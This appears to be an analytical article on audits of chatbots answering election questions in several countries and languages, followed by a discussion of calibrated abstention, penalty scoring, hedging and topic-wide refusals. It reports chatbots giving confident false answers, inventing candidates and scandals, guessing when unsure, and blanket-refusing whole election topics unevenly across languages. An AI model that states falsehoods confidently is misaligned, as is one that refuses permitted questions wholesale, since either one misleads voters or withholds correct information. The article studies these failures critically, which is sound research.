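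The chatbots occasionally gave links when answering in English, but almost never when answering in the local languages. This suggests that they rarely searched the web when answering in Akan or Ga, although a chatbot can search without showing its sources. If they rarely searched, the results mostly reflect what the 2024 models had learned in training about Ghanaian election rules, and newer chatbots that search more often may do considerably better.

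### Sri Lanka

The Sri Lankan test took place between 4 and 7 April 2025, before the country's first local elections in almost seven years. Democracy Reporting International put 16 questions about the electoral process to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and DeepSeek in English, Sinhala and Tamil. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Language | Correct | Partly correct | False or misleading | Declined |
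|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinhala | 46 | 7 | 11 | 0 |
| English | 44 | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| Tamil | 41 | 9 | 14 | 0 |

Overall, 131 of the 192 answers about Sri Lanka were correct (68%), a far higher share than for Senegal or Ghana. The questions, chatbots and markers differed between countries, so this does not prove that chatbots knew more about Sri Lanka. Web search may partly explain the better result, since some answers linked to news articles or the election commission's website.

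The chatbots did best in Sinhala and worst in Tamil, results that Democracy Reporting International says suggest "a clear linguistic inequality". But the gap is five answers out of 64, and one question accounts for most of it. When a resident asked in Tamil how to register to vote, all four chatbots described the online process correctly but added that voters could register at regional offices, which was not possible for these elections. If those four answers had been right, Tamil would have had 45 correct answers, one more than English.

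The finding shows that answers in a low-resource language are not always worse than answers in English. It also shows that asking several chatbots is not a safe way to check an answer. All four gave the same wrong advice in Tamil, perhaps because they relied on the same page or on similar training data. A voter who compared them would have become more confident in that advice. Cho and colleagues saw a similar problem in models that repeated the same error every time they answered a question about North Korea.

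Results varied more between chatbots than between languages. Out of 48 answers, Gemini gave 37 that were correct and five that were false or misleading, while DeepSeek gave 27 correct and 17 false or misleading. DeepSeek gave over two-fifths of all the false or misleading answers in the test.

The chatbots did best on stable facts, such as how the electoral system works, and worst on current ones. All four gave wrong or outdated information when asked for the main candidates. ChatGPT cited the number of candidates in a presidential election, and DeepSeek listed presidential and parliamentary candidates as if they were standing in 2025. The question was awkward because voters were electing local councillors across the country, not choosing from a short list of national candidates. A good answer would have explained this and said that no current list was available. The chatbots instead gave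 names from Wikipedia, news sites and earlier elections.

Gemini answered every question in Sri Lanka, though it had refused 26 of 28 in Senegal and 73% in Ghana. Democracy Reporting International suggests that Google may have changed its policy or applied its restrictions unevenly across countries and languages. If AfricTivistes' later date is right, Gemini refused questions about Senegal in the same month that it answered them about Sri Lanka. In either case, the difference probably reflects Google's rules more than the model's knowledge, so a voter can't judge how confident the model is by whether Gemini answers.

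The researchers also asked which party to vote for if one was concerned about workers' rights or the rights of sexual minorities. They judged four of Copilot's six replies to be biased, mainly because the chatbot described the positions of the large parties and left out relevant smaller ones. Six replies is a very small sample, but a voter is less likely to notice an omitted party than a factual error.

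### Hungary's new party

Such an omission occurred in Hungary. In March 2026, weeks before the parliamentary election, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) tested the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini for *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026). Researchers used Voksmonitor, a Hungarian tool that matches voters to parties, to get the policy positions of the five parties with national lists. They presented each party's positions as a voter's own views and asked whom to vote for, or what percentage of the views matched each party. They repeated every prompt ten times.

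The preliminary report covers the profiles of Fidesz, which had governed for 16 years, and Tisza, its main challenger. When the researchers asked whom to vote for, the results were:

| | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Tisza profile: chose Tisza as the best match | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Tisza profile: mentioned Tisza at all | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Fidesz profile: chose Fidesz as the best match | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
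| Fidesz profile: mentioned Tisza at all | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

When given a profile that matched Tisza's views exactly, ChatGPT never ranked Tisza first. In half of its answers, it named as the closest match the Democratic Coalition, a small party that polls gave almost no chance of passing the 5% threshold for seats. Every answer also discussed parties that were not standing. Tisza later defeated Fidesz and won a two-thirds majority.

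With only ten answers per cell, a true rate of up to about 30% could still produce zero out of ten. But the answers to the second type of question, which asked for percentage matches, support the same conclusion. ChatGPT gave scores to many parties but never to Tisza. It gave scores to Fidesz and to the Democratic Coalition in 90% of its answers.

Liberties does not establish why this happened or report whether the chatbots searched the web. Outdated training data is a likely reason, because Tisza rose to prominence only in 2024. Current news about the election would have been full of Tisza, so ChatGPT probably did not search for it or did not use what it found. This differs from the Sri Lankan case, where the chatbots had no page to find.

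Gemini's problem seems to have been different. It mentioned Tisza in most of its answers to the Tisza profile and gave the party a score in 90% of its percentage answers, so it could name the party, but it recognised the party's positions in only one of ten attempts. Attia and Chudziak likewise found that models could name Japanese and South Korean parties but lacked detailed information about their programmes. Matching a profile to a new party is especially hard because less has been written about its positions.

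The chatbots' answers often included a disclaimer that they could not tell anyone how to vote or calculate an exact match, followed by detailed advice or percentages. ChatGPT declined to give percentages in only 10% of cases. Given identical Fidesz profiles, it put the match with the Socialist party at 25–35% in one answer and 60–70% in another. These percentages describe how closely a voter's views fit a party, not the chatbot's confidence. But the narrow ranges imply that each estimate is accurate to within a few points, and they are at least 25 points apart, so at least one must be wrong.

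A warning at the start of an answer helps a voter little if it appears whether or not the rest is reliable. Liberties suggests it may even increase trust, because the chatbot appears careful before it presents its figures.

Liberties completed the study in July. Its own summary, Simon's *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*, reports that the results for all five parties confirmed that both chatbots often failed to identify the right party. The set of parties they discussed also changed between identical prompts. Simon does not claim that the errors affected the election result, and the winning party clearly did not need ChatGPT's recommendation to take two-thirds of the seats. A smaller new party might suffer more from being left out.

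Each profile matched one party's positions exactly, whereas real voters rarely agree with one party on everything. The exact match should have made the task easier. But few people would paste a full list of policy positions into a chatbot, and someone who just asked which parties were standing might have prompted a search and received a better answer.

### News questions in 18 countries

The EBU and BBC study is much larger, with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries working in 14 languages. In May and June 2025, they put the same 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists assessed 2,709 answers and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them. The most common problems were sourcing, in 31% of answers, and accuracy, in 20%.

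The 45% figure counts answers with a significant issue, which can include factually correct answers that cited no source or presented an opinion as fact. Gemini raised the average considerably. It had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing, while the other three chatbots averaged about 34%. Just over half of Gemini's answers contained sourcing claims that were wrong or impossible to verify, such as a statement attributed to a broadcaster without a link to that broadcaster.

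Results varied widely between the broadcasters:

| Type of significant issue | All answers | Lowest broadcaster | Highest broadcaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 45% | 26% | 67% |
| Accuracy | 20% | 8% | 40% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 14% | 51% |

Each broadcaster assessed only about 120 answers per language, but this small sample does not fully explain the spread. If the true rate were 45% everywhere, chance would typically produce results between about 36% and 54%. Some of the remaining variation may come from the chatbots' command of each language, the availability of sources, or differences in how strictly the journalists applied the same scale. The EBU warns that the study was not designed to compare countries or languages, so the range cannot show that chatbots are less accurate in Georgia than in Germany, for example.

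The study mainly tests whether chatbots can handle well-covered news in different languages, so it also provides little evidence about how they handle local politics. The common questions covered subjects such as Donald Trump's tariffs, NATO and the 2026 World Cup, which are reported on in every language. Broadcasters could add questions about their own countries, but the headline figures exclude these.

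Even there, fast-changing facts caused problems. 47% of answers about the number of people killed in the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the World Cup. The death toll changed from one report to the next, so a search could return several figures that had each been correct when published. A changing list of candidates in a smaller country would create the same difficulty, with far fewer reports to help identify the latest version.

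The chatbots refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, including those the broadcasters had added. That is about 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC test. A fifth of answers had significant accuracy problems, so declining to answer did very little to prevent errors. The questions did not invite the chatbots to abstain, and many had answers that were easy to find. A well-calibrated chatbot would therefore also have answered most of them, but it would have declined the harder ones or expressed doubt about them.

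Among answers assessed by the BBC alone, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% between the two tests. This is one of the few cases in which the same organisation repeated a test, and the improvement suggests that the results from Ghana and Senegal may not describe today's chatbots.

### Local gaps in rich countries

Chatbots can handle some places or rules badly even in a country with an enormous amount of political text. In June 2026, de la Fuente and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark 15 ordinary questions about voting in each of ten US states. They asked every question in English and Spanish and got 900 answers in each language.

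The chatbots' answers were accurate and complete 71% of the time in English and 55% of the time in Spanish. All six models did worse in Spanish, with GPT-5.5 falling from 89% to 82% and DeepSeek from about 64% to 40%. With this many answers, the 16-point gap is far too large to be chance, unlike the gaps in Senegal and Sri Lanka. Spanish is one of the best-documented languages in the world, so a large amount of text in a language does not by itself ensure equally good answers.

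Most of the gap between English and Spanish answers came from omissions. Spanish answers more often had the right basic information but left out a deadline, an exception or an accepted form of identification, which can still keep someone from voting. The share of outdated or inaccurate answers differed less, at 12% in English and 18% in Spanish. When users asked whether they could vote by mail in a given state, the chatbots gave an accurate and complete answer 77% of the time in English and 42% of the time in Spanish.

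The models cited a similar mix of sources in both languages, and the Spanish answers were at least as long, so neither sources nor length explains the gap. The models may have searched less often in Spanish. On a separate set of questions that contained misleading claims about elections, about 3% of English answers and one in six Spanish answers had no links. If the same was true of ordinary questions, it would explain part of the gap, given how poor the answers without citations were.

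Comparing states helps to show whether errors come from missing sources or weak models. In Arizona, no model exceeded 70% and the scores were fairly close. A temporary law had changed the deadline for correcting a mismatched signature on a postal ballot from five business days to five calendar days, and every model except Gemini gave the old deadline. When models make the same mistake, the correct information is probably hard to find. In Ohio, scores ranged from 30% to 83%, so the information was available to a model that could find and interpret it.

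The same comparison can be made in Sri Lanka. All four chatbots failed on questions about the candidates, which suggests that web pages about them are missing, while DeepSeek's many additional errors suggest a weaker model. Better models would reduce the additional errors, but fixing the errors about candidates would require someone to publish the information.

How a user phrases a question also matters, since models may leave out an exception to a rule unless the user knows enough to ask about it. Utah asks voters to write four digits of an identification number on postal ballots, but officials can still verify a ballot by its signature if the digits are missing. When asked directly about this rule, models mentioned the signature check in 10 of 12 answers. When asked three broader questions about postal voting, they mentioned the digits in 9 of 36 answers and the signature check in only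 four.

The language gap almost disappeared for the misleading claims, of which the models rejected 91% in English and 89% in Spanish. Many of these claims were well-known allegations about American elections that journalists had already investigated and corrected, and the models did worse on vaguer claims. De la Fuente and colleagues caution that the result may not extend to new or very local rumours. Rumours about parties in countries that get little coverage will often be both new and very local.

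They chose states with recent legal changes or disputes, so the results probably overstate errors in the United States as a whole. They also tested five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the public apps' election safeguards. A later test of seven chatbots for a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, also partly used a developer interface. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that 14% of the chatbots' October answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, including about one in three of Claude's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it had obtained similar results on the web.

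Tests in Scotland found more errors, including about individual candidates. Demos, a British think tank, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Grok and the companion chatbot Replika before the Scottish Parliament election of May 2026. It put 75 questions about three constituencies to each service on 27 March, according to Robinson in *A Scottish Post*. Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services* reports that 34.1% of the answers contained factual errors, which would be about 128 of 375.

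The errors included a wrong election date, wrong advice on whether voters needed identification, an invented candidate, and invented scandals about expenses and nepotism. Voters need photo identification at UK general elections but not at Scottish Parliament elections, and the mistake about identification may have come from confusing the two, since far more has been written about the UK rule. Models could make the same kind of mistake about a small country whose institutions resemble those of a larger, better-documented one.

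The invented scandals are harder to attribute to outdated pages. There may be only a few pages about each candidate in a Scottish constituency, which leaves a model with more gaps to fill. But Replika, which is designed for companionship rather than finding information, may have raised the overall error rate, so an error rate for each service is more useful to voters than the average.

In the same month, BBC Wales journalists posed as voters and asked five chatbots about the Senedd election, and several gave inaccurate or confusing answers, according to CARE (2026), a Christian campaign group. In the Netherlands, a regulator found that chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones before the municipal elections of March 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*. This resembles ChatGPT's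 treatment of Tisza, but unlike Tisza, a local party may never get enough coverage for a later model to learn about it.

### Who runs the audits and what they count

Most of these organisations want companies or governments to change something. Democracy Reporting International and AfricTivistes have long argued that chatbots should decline election questions, although this has drawbacks, and they count a refusal as better than a wrong answer. Liberties wants the European Commission to regulate ChatGPT and Gemini as very large search engines, and says in its preliminary report that the research will support that campaign. The EBU's members are publishers who want more control over how AI companies use their journalism and who fear losing readers to chatbots.

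The counts can still be right despite these aims. Many of the errors, such as a false election date, are easy to check, and several of the organisations kept copies of the answers. The aims more likely influenced which questions the organisations chose and which results they emphasised. The Senegal and Sri Lanka studies both presented a difference of four or five answers as evidence of inequality between languages. The 45% in the EBU's headline includes both invented facts and missing links.

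The grading also involved judgement. Liberties had two researchers code every answer independently, and de la Fuente and colleagues had analysts recheck 300 answers, as well as those that differed most between English and Spanish. In Ghana, the researchers asked each chatbot each question only once, so a second attempt could have changed some of the results. The Hungarian test shows how much answers to identical prompts can vary.

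None of the audits measured calibration. They recorded whether answers were right and sometimes whether they sounded confident, but not a probability for each answer. Their strongest evidence is that chatbots gave many wrong answers without a useful warning. Researchers could learn more by asking chatbots to state their confidence in each answer and recording whether they searched. They could then see whether confidence falls when a search finds nothing.

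An error in an answer also does not necessarily leave a voter misinformed. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that people who used chatbots to look up political issues gained about as much knowledge as people who used search engines. This is good evidence against assuming that chatbots make voters less informed overall, but it concerns political issues in general, on which the chatbots could draw on plenty of sources. A Wolof speaker who asks about a local party list may get a less accurate answer and have fewer other places to check it.

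## What honest abstention would require

Most of the chatbots in the election audits answered nearly every question, whether or not they were right, while Gemini refused almost every question about Senegal. Voters can't learn what the model knows from either habit. An honest chatbot would answer when it is probably right and abstain when it probably isn't. To do this, it needs a rule for when to answer, a threshold that holds for the user's language and the country in question, and wording that people understand. It should also be able to give a partial answer.

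### A penalty for wrong answers

Ordinary grading gives a wrong answer and an abstention the same score, zero, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing wrong answers. Each question includes a confidence threshold t, between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

If a model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

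p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is better than abstaining if this expected score is above zero, the score for abstaining. Multiplying the expected score by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. The model should therefore answer if p is greater than t and abstain if it is smaller.

Suppose a model is 40% sure who leads a small party in Lesotho:

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for answering |
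|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | +0.4 |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | +0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.4 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.0 |

At t = 0.75, the expected score is 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4, so the model should abstain. (Kalai and colleagues give the penalty at this threshold as 2, but their formula gives 3.) Some human exams, including Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties.

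The right threshold depends on the harm a mistake could do. A wrong election date can make someone miss the vote, while a wrong name for a junior minister usually matters less. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match the penalty to the harm in every case, and would accept a somewhat arbitrary threshold as long as the instructions state it. Testers could then ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model makes fewer errors as the threshold rises. They would not need to see the model's internal probabilities, so the method suits commercial chatbots.

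Penalties can change which model looks best. In the test on Japanese and South Korean parties, models judged how much each party emphasised an issue on a four-level scale. The percentages that Attia and Chudziak published give these scores at t = 0.5, counting near misses as wrong:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 20.8% | 25.0% | 54.2% | −4.2 |
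| DeepSeek-V3 | 26.4% | 69.4% | 4.2% | −43.0 |
| Mistral Large | 16.7% | 82.0% | 1.4% | −65.3 |

DeepSeek-V3 had the most correct answers of the seven models tested, but it lost far more points for wrong answers than Claude Sonnet did. Claude Sonnet scores higher than DeepSeek at any threshold above about 11%. Counting near misses as wrong is harsh, since they were only one level off. If they scored zero instead, the ranking would stay the same, with Claude Sonnet at about +18, DeepSeek at about +1 and Mistral Large at about −15.

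With near misses counted as wrong, all three models scored worse than a model that declined every question, which would score zero. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* shows that a model's score is positive only if its accuracy on the questions it attempts exceeds the threshold, and Claude Sonnet's accuracy on those it attempted was 45%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the instructions told the models to say when they were not confident but did not mention a threshold or a penalty.

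### Thresholds for each language and country

The rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate. Suppose the threshold is 75% and a model is 80% confident in all its answers about the cabinets of two countries, so it answers every question. If it is right 85% of the time about one country and 50% about the other, it will average +0.4 points per question on the first and −1 on the second.

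Yao and colleagues found that the right threshold for accepting an answer varies widely between languages. In their voice-assistant test, the lowest threshold that kept errors among gpt-6-luna's accepted answers to 5% was 0.52 in English and ranged from 0.44 to 0.94 across 51 languages. When they chose a threshold using English examples and applied it to new examples in every language, the error rate exceeded 5% in 12 languages and reached 11% in Albanian.

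The obvious remedy is to set a separate threshold for each language, but this requires many questions with known answers, because the lowest threshold that meets a target on a small sample often does so by luck. With 83 examples per language, the separate thresholds missed the 5% target on new examples almost half the time.

A stricter method accepts a threshold only when there is good evidence that it meets the target. If the true error rate is 5%, the chance of seeing no errors in n answers is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 10% when n is 45. A developer therefore needs at least 45 accepted answers without a mistake to be 90% confident that the error rate is at most 5%. One mistake raises the number to 77. These figures apply to a single threshold chosen in advance. A developer who tries 50 thresholds and corrects for the extra chances of a lucky result needs 122 answers without a mistake.

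In the audits in Ghana, Senegal and Sri Lanka, each chatbot received 11 to 16 election questions per language. Even if a chatbot answered all 16 correctly, its true error rate could be 13%.

Yao and colleagues found that 300 examples per language were enough to certify a threshold in 63% of cases for Microsoft's system and 55% for Perplexity's, but only 11% for OpenAI's. Weaker guarantees need fewer examples. Vangala and Navya (2026), whom Yao and colleagues cite, had a classifier produce sets of labels that should contain the right one 90% of the time. A threshold shared across languages met that target on average but reached only 77.5% in Somali. Giving each language its own threshold fixed this with 100 to 200 examples per language.

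*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a similar procedure for question answering. The procedure estimates the error rate at each threshold, calculates an upper bound on that rate, and chooses the most permissive threshold whose bound is within the limit. Such guarantees generally assume that future questions resemble the ones used for testing. An election can suddenly violate that assumption, because a threshold tested on questions about a long-serving cabinet may not work for questions about the ministers who replace it.

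Thresholds may also need checking by country, which none of these studies did. In Grimbly's tests, the AUROC for English exam questions was 0.82 overall but 0.54 on the hardest tenth, which is close to chance. If questions about Lesotho are hard for a model in the same way, a threshold chosen with questions about France may fail on them even when both sets are in English. Checking 50 countries in two languages each, with 300 questions per combination, would take 30,000 verified answers.

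A threshold also applies to only one model and one measure of confidence. Alfarano and colleagues, who give guidance on choosing abstention thresholds in several languages, found that the best measure depends on model size. The choice of measure can also matter more in some languages than in others. In Grimbly's tests, stated confidence and token probabilities were about equally well calibrated in English, but in African languages stated confidence was worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.56 compared with 0.43 for token probabilities. A developer who switches measures would have to check every threshold again.

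Even with well-chosen thresholds, systems handle fewer requests in some languages than in others. When Yao and colleagues set each language's threshold for a 5% error rate, the share of requests handled was still 17 to 19 percentage points higher in English than the average for other languages. Translating the requests into English narrowed the gap to 7 to 14 points, but translation cannot supply facts the model never learned, such as an election result.

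In some languages, a low error rate may be out of reach. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports these error rates for two models:

| Model and language | Answering every question | Answering the most confident 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 44% | 10% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 57% | 35% |
| Jais, English | 63% | 45% |
| Jais, Arabic | 69% | 54% |

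Qwen declined to answer four in five Arabic questions and still got more than a third of the ones it answered wrong. The Arabic and English questions came from different tests, so language may not explain the whole gap between the Arabic and English results.

### Teaching a model to check its own answers

When confidence separates right answers from wrong ones this poorly, developers need a better signal. An early attempt came from Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*. Their method has three steps:

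1. The model proposes an answer.
2. It writes a paragraph of feedback on that answer in each of several languages.
3. It reads the feedback and judges whether the answer is true, abstaining if it decides that the answer is false.

They expected that feedback in languages related to that of the question would reveal gaps that a model could miss when working in one language. They tested this with Aya-13B, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions in 26 languages besides English, seven of them low-resource. Yao and colleagues note in their summary of the work that existing abstention methods, developed for English, became less accurate in low-resource languages. Grimbly adds that models sometimes stated nearly the same confidence for every question.

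The models are obsolete, but Grimbly's results suggest that the problem remains in newer ones. More recently, researchers have looked for simpler solutions. For example, Alfarano and colleagues tested reasoning in English, and Kyriakou and colleagues trained a probe on French. A probe that also works in other languages could reduce the number of examples needed in each.

None of this work tested questions about officeholders, where self-checking has a weakness. If a model's training data list a former minister as the current one in French, English and Wolof, the model's feedback in all three languages may confirm the same outdated answer.

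### Wording that readers understand

Users also need to know how far to trust the answers a chatbot does give. The same hedge can have different effects in different languages, as Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They had GPT-4o and two Llama models answer about 7,500 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and include a phrase expressing a level of certainty in each answer. Native or advanced speakers rated GPT-4o's phrases as strong ("I am 100% sure it is"), moderate ("It is most likely") or weak ("I think").

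GPT-4o's wording followed the norms of each language. In Japanese, 59% of its phrases were weak, while in Mandarin 80% were strong. When it used strong wording, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 15–18% in the other languages.

The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each participant saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, along with the start of a reply, such as "I think it's...". They chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer. Rathi and colleagues multiplied the share of strongly worded replies that people relied on by the share of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong:

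| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on strong wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated risk of relying on a wrong answer | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

These risk estimates are rough, because the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography questions. They also apply only to strongly worded answers, which may be less common in Japanese. The evidence on hedges is firmer, because the same people read both languages, and they were more likely to rely on a weakly worded reply in Japanese than in English. Speakers of a language in which "I think" is routine may not take it as a warning.

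People relied even more on plain statements, such as "The answer is...", than on strongly worded ones. A chatbot that names a minister without expressing uncertainty therefore seems certain, whatever its internal confidence.

The study covered only languages with plenty of text and used models from 2024. Nobody knows whether a translated "I'm not certain" would lead a Wolof speaker to check an answer. Developers could find out by giving Wolof speakers the same choice between relying on a reply and looking up the answer.

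A chatbot could instead state a probability, but Kalai and colleagues warn that this can sound unnatural, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th." The probability also helps only if it is calibrated in the user's language. A fixed disclaimer, like those in the Hungarian test, can't replace a calibrated probability.

### Partial answers

A chatbot that can't answer a question fully may still be able to give a useful partial answer. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a model should give the most useful response for which its confidence is at least a threshold t. If it can't give someone's exact birthday, for example, it might say "sometime in autumn".

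For political offices, adding a date can have the same effect. Suppose a user asks who the fisheries minister of Tovania, a fictional country, is. The model is 40% sure that Ilana Toru holds the post today, but 95% sure that she held it in March. With a threshold of 0.75, it should not name her as the current minister, but it can say this:

> Ilana Toru was Tovania's fisheries minister in March 2026, according to the government gazette. Tovania held an election in June, and I could not find a list of the new cabinet, so I don't know whether she still holds the post. The prime minister's office announces appointments and should be able to confirm the current minister.

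The date should be the source's, not the developer's official knowledge cutoff, which may overstate how recent the model's knowledge of a small country is. The reply also specifies exactly what the model doesn't know, unlike the Spanish answers about US voting rules that left out a deadline or an exception without any warning.

Referring a user to an official website helps only if the site has the information, and it may not. Sri Lanka's, for example, lacked information about candidates. Models can also invent references, so a chatbot should link only to pages it has opened. A gazette published in French is of little use to someone who reads only Wolof, so a local radio station or an office with a telephone line may be a better suggestion.

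Partial answers are difficult to grade. If any true statement earned a full point, a model asked to name Tovania's fisheries minister could score well by replying that the country has one. But counting every partial answer as an abstention would give models no reward for correct but incomplete information. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is too crude. A fairer test would grade each claim separately and give most of the credit for the fact the user asked for.

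### Refusing the whole topic

Companies could avoid these difficulties by having chatbots decline all questions about elections, as Democracy Reporting International has long recommended. For *Inconsistent and Unreliable*, the organization's report on Germany's federal election, Weinmann and Allen (2025) asked six chatbots 15 questions about the electoral process, each in German and English. Gemini and Copilot refused them all. The other four gave 120 answers, 20 of which were false or misleading. Weinmann and Allen consider refusal responsible because a user who gets no answer can look elsewhere. They want chatbots to decline other political questions too, in every language.

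Refusing to answer questions on a topic prevents false answers even when a model's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, and outsiders can easily check whether a company applies this rule.

Refusal also withholds correct answers. In Sri Lanka, where Democracy Reporting International called refusal "often the safest option", it would have prevented 39 false or misleading answers and withheld 131 correct ones. In Tamil alone, it would have prevented 14 and withheld 41.

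The penalty rule gives a way to weigh the two. Refusing everything scores zero, so answering everything is better only if the share of correct answers exceeds the threshold:

| Test | Answers attempted | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka | 190 | 69% |
| Germany | 120 | About 63% |
| Senegal | 100 | 30% |
| Ghana | About 178 | About 30% |

At a threshold of 0.5, answering everything was better than refusing everything in Sri Lanka and Germany, but worse in Senegal and Ghana. At 0.75, refusing everything was better in all four countries. These results count partly correct answers as wrong. If partly correct answers scored zero instead, answering everything would be slightly better in Sri Lanka and Germany even at 0.75, but refusing everything would still be better in Senegal and Ghana at either threshold. Newer chatbots might do better in those two countries.

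The rule assumes that abstaining costs nothing, which is more realistic for a German voter with a good official website than for someone who can find little about an election in their own language. If getting no answer costs the user a points, answering pays when

p > t − a(1 − t)

With t = 0.75 and a one-point penalty for abstaining, the threshold for answering falls from 75% to 50%. Speakers of small languages might therefore prefer a chatbot that takes more risks. But they may also have fewer ways to discover that an answer is wrong, which makes errors more harmful and raises the threshold again. Which effect is larger probably depends on the question. A voter may not be able to undo the harm from a wrong polling date, but a doubtful description of a party's history can still be a useful start.

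Companies have also applied refusals unevenly. Weinmann and Allen report that in June 2024 Copilot declined questions about the European elections in English but gave wrong answers in other languages. Gemini refused every question about the German election in January 2025 but answered every question about Sri Lanka's in April. Refusals meant to protect voters may therefore do less for those who use smaller languages than for those who use English.

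In principle, selective abstention is better than either extreme because it keeps the answers that are probably right. With current confidence measures, however, it may differ little from refusing the whole topic in the weakest languages. Grimbly found that only 7.6% of questions would be answered for African languages, and a user would find it hard to tell such a chatbot from one that refuses them all. But a chatbot that abstains selectively can answer more questions as its knowledge and confidence improve, whereas a topic refusal lasts until the company changes its policy.

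A narrower refusal would cover only voting advice, which Brazil's Superior Electoral Tribunal banned chatbots from giving in March 2026. In an opinion piece for Tech Policy Press, Marie Erikson argues that the ban goes too far. She writes that online tools that match voters to parties mostly attract educated people who already follow politics, while a chatbot can respond to anyone at their own level of knowledge. She would prefer independent audits of the advice. But she doesn't show that the people who gain access this way would receive good advice, and the Hungarian test, in which ChatGPT never chose Tisza for a voter who shared all the party's positions, is a reason for doubt. A chatbot that declines to recommend a party can still say who is standing and when the polls open, so this refusal would withhold far less than the ones Democracy Reporting International wants.

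### Rules that outsiders can check

Developers also publish rules on how their models should handle uncertainty. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules of an earlier version, including "Express uncertainty" and, within certain safety limits, "No topic is off limits". Together, these two rules favour abstaining on particular questions over refusing to discuss elections at all.

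Models do not always follow rules like these. Well after that version appeared, GPT-5.6 Sol still guessed on most of the AA-Omniscience questions it could not answer. A general instruction to express uncertainty also does not specify how sure a model must be before it names a minister, or whether the same standard applies in Wolof as in English.

A developer could make the commitment testable by publishing the threshold its chatbot uses, the share of questions it answers, and its error rate on those questions. Yao and colleagues recommend reporting the share answered for each language at the threshold in use. For political questions, developers would need to report the share answered and the error rate for each country as well as each language.
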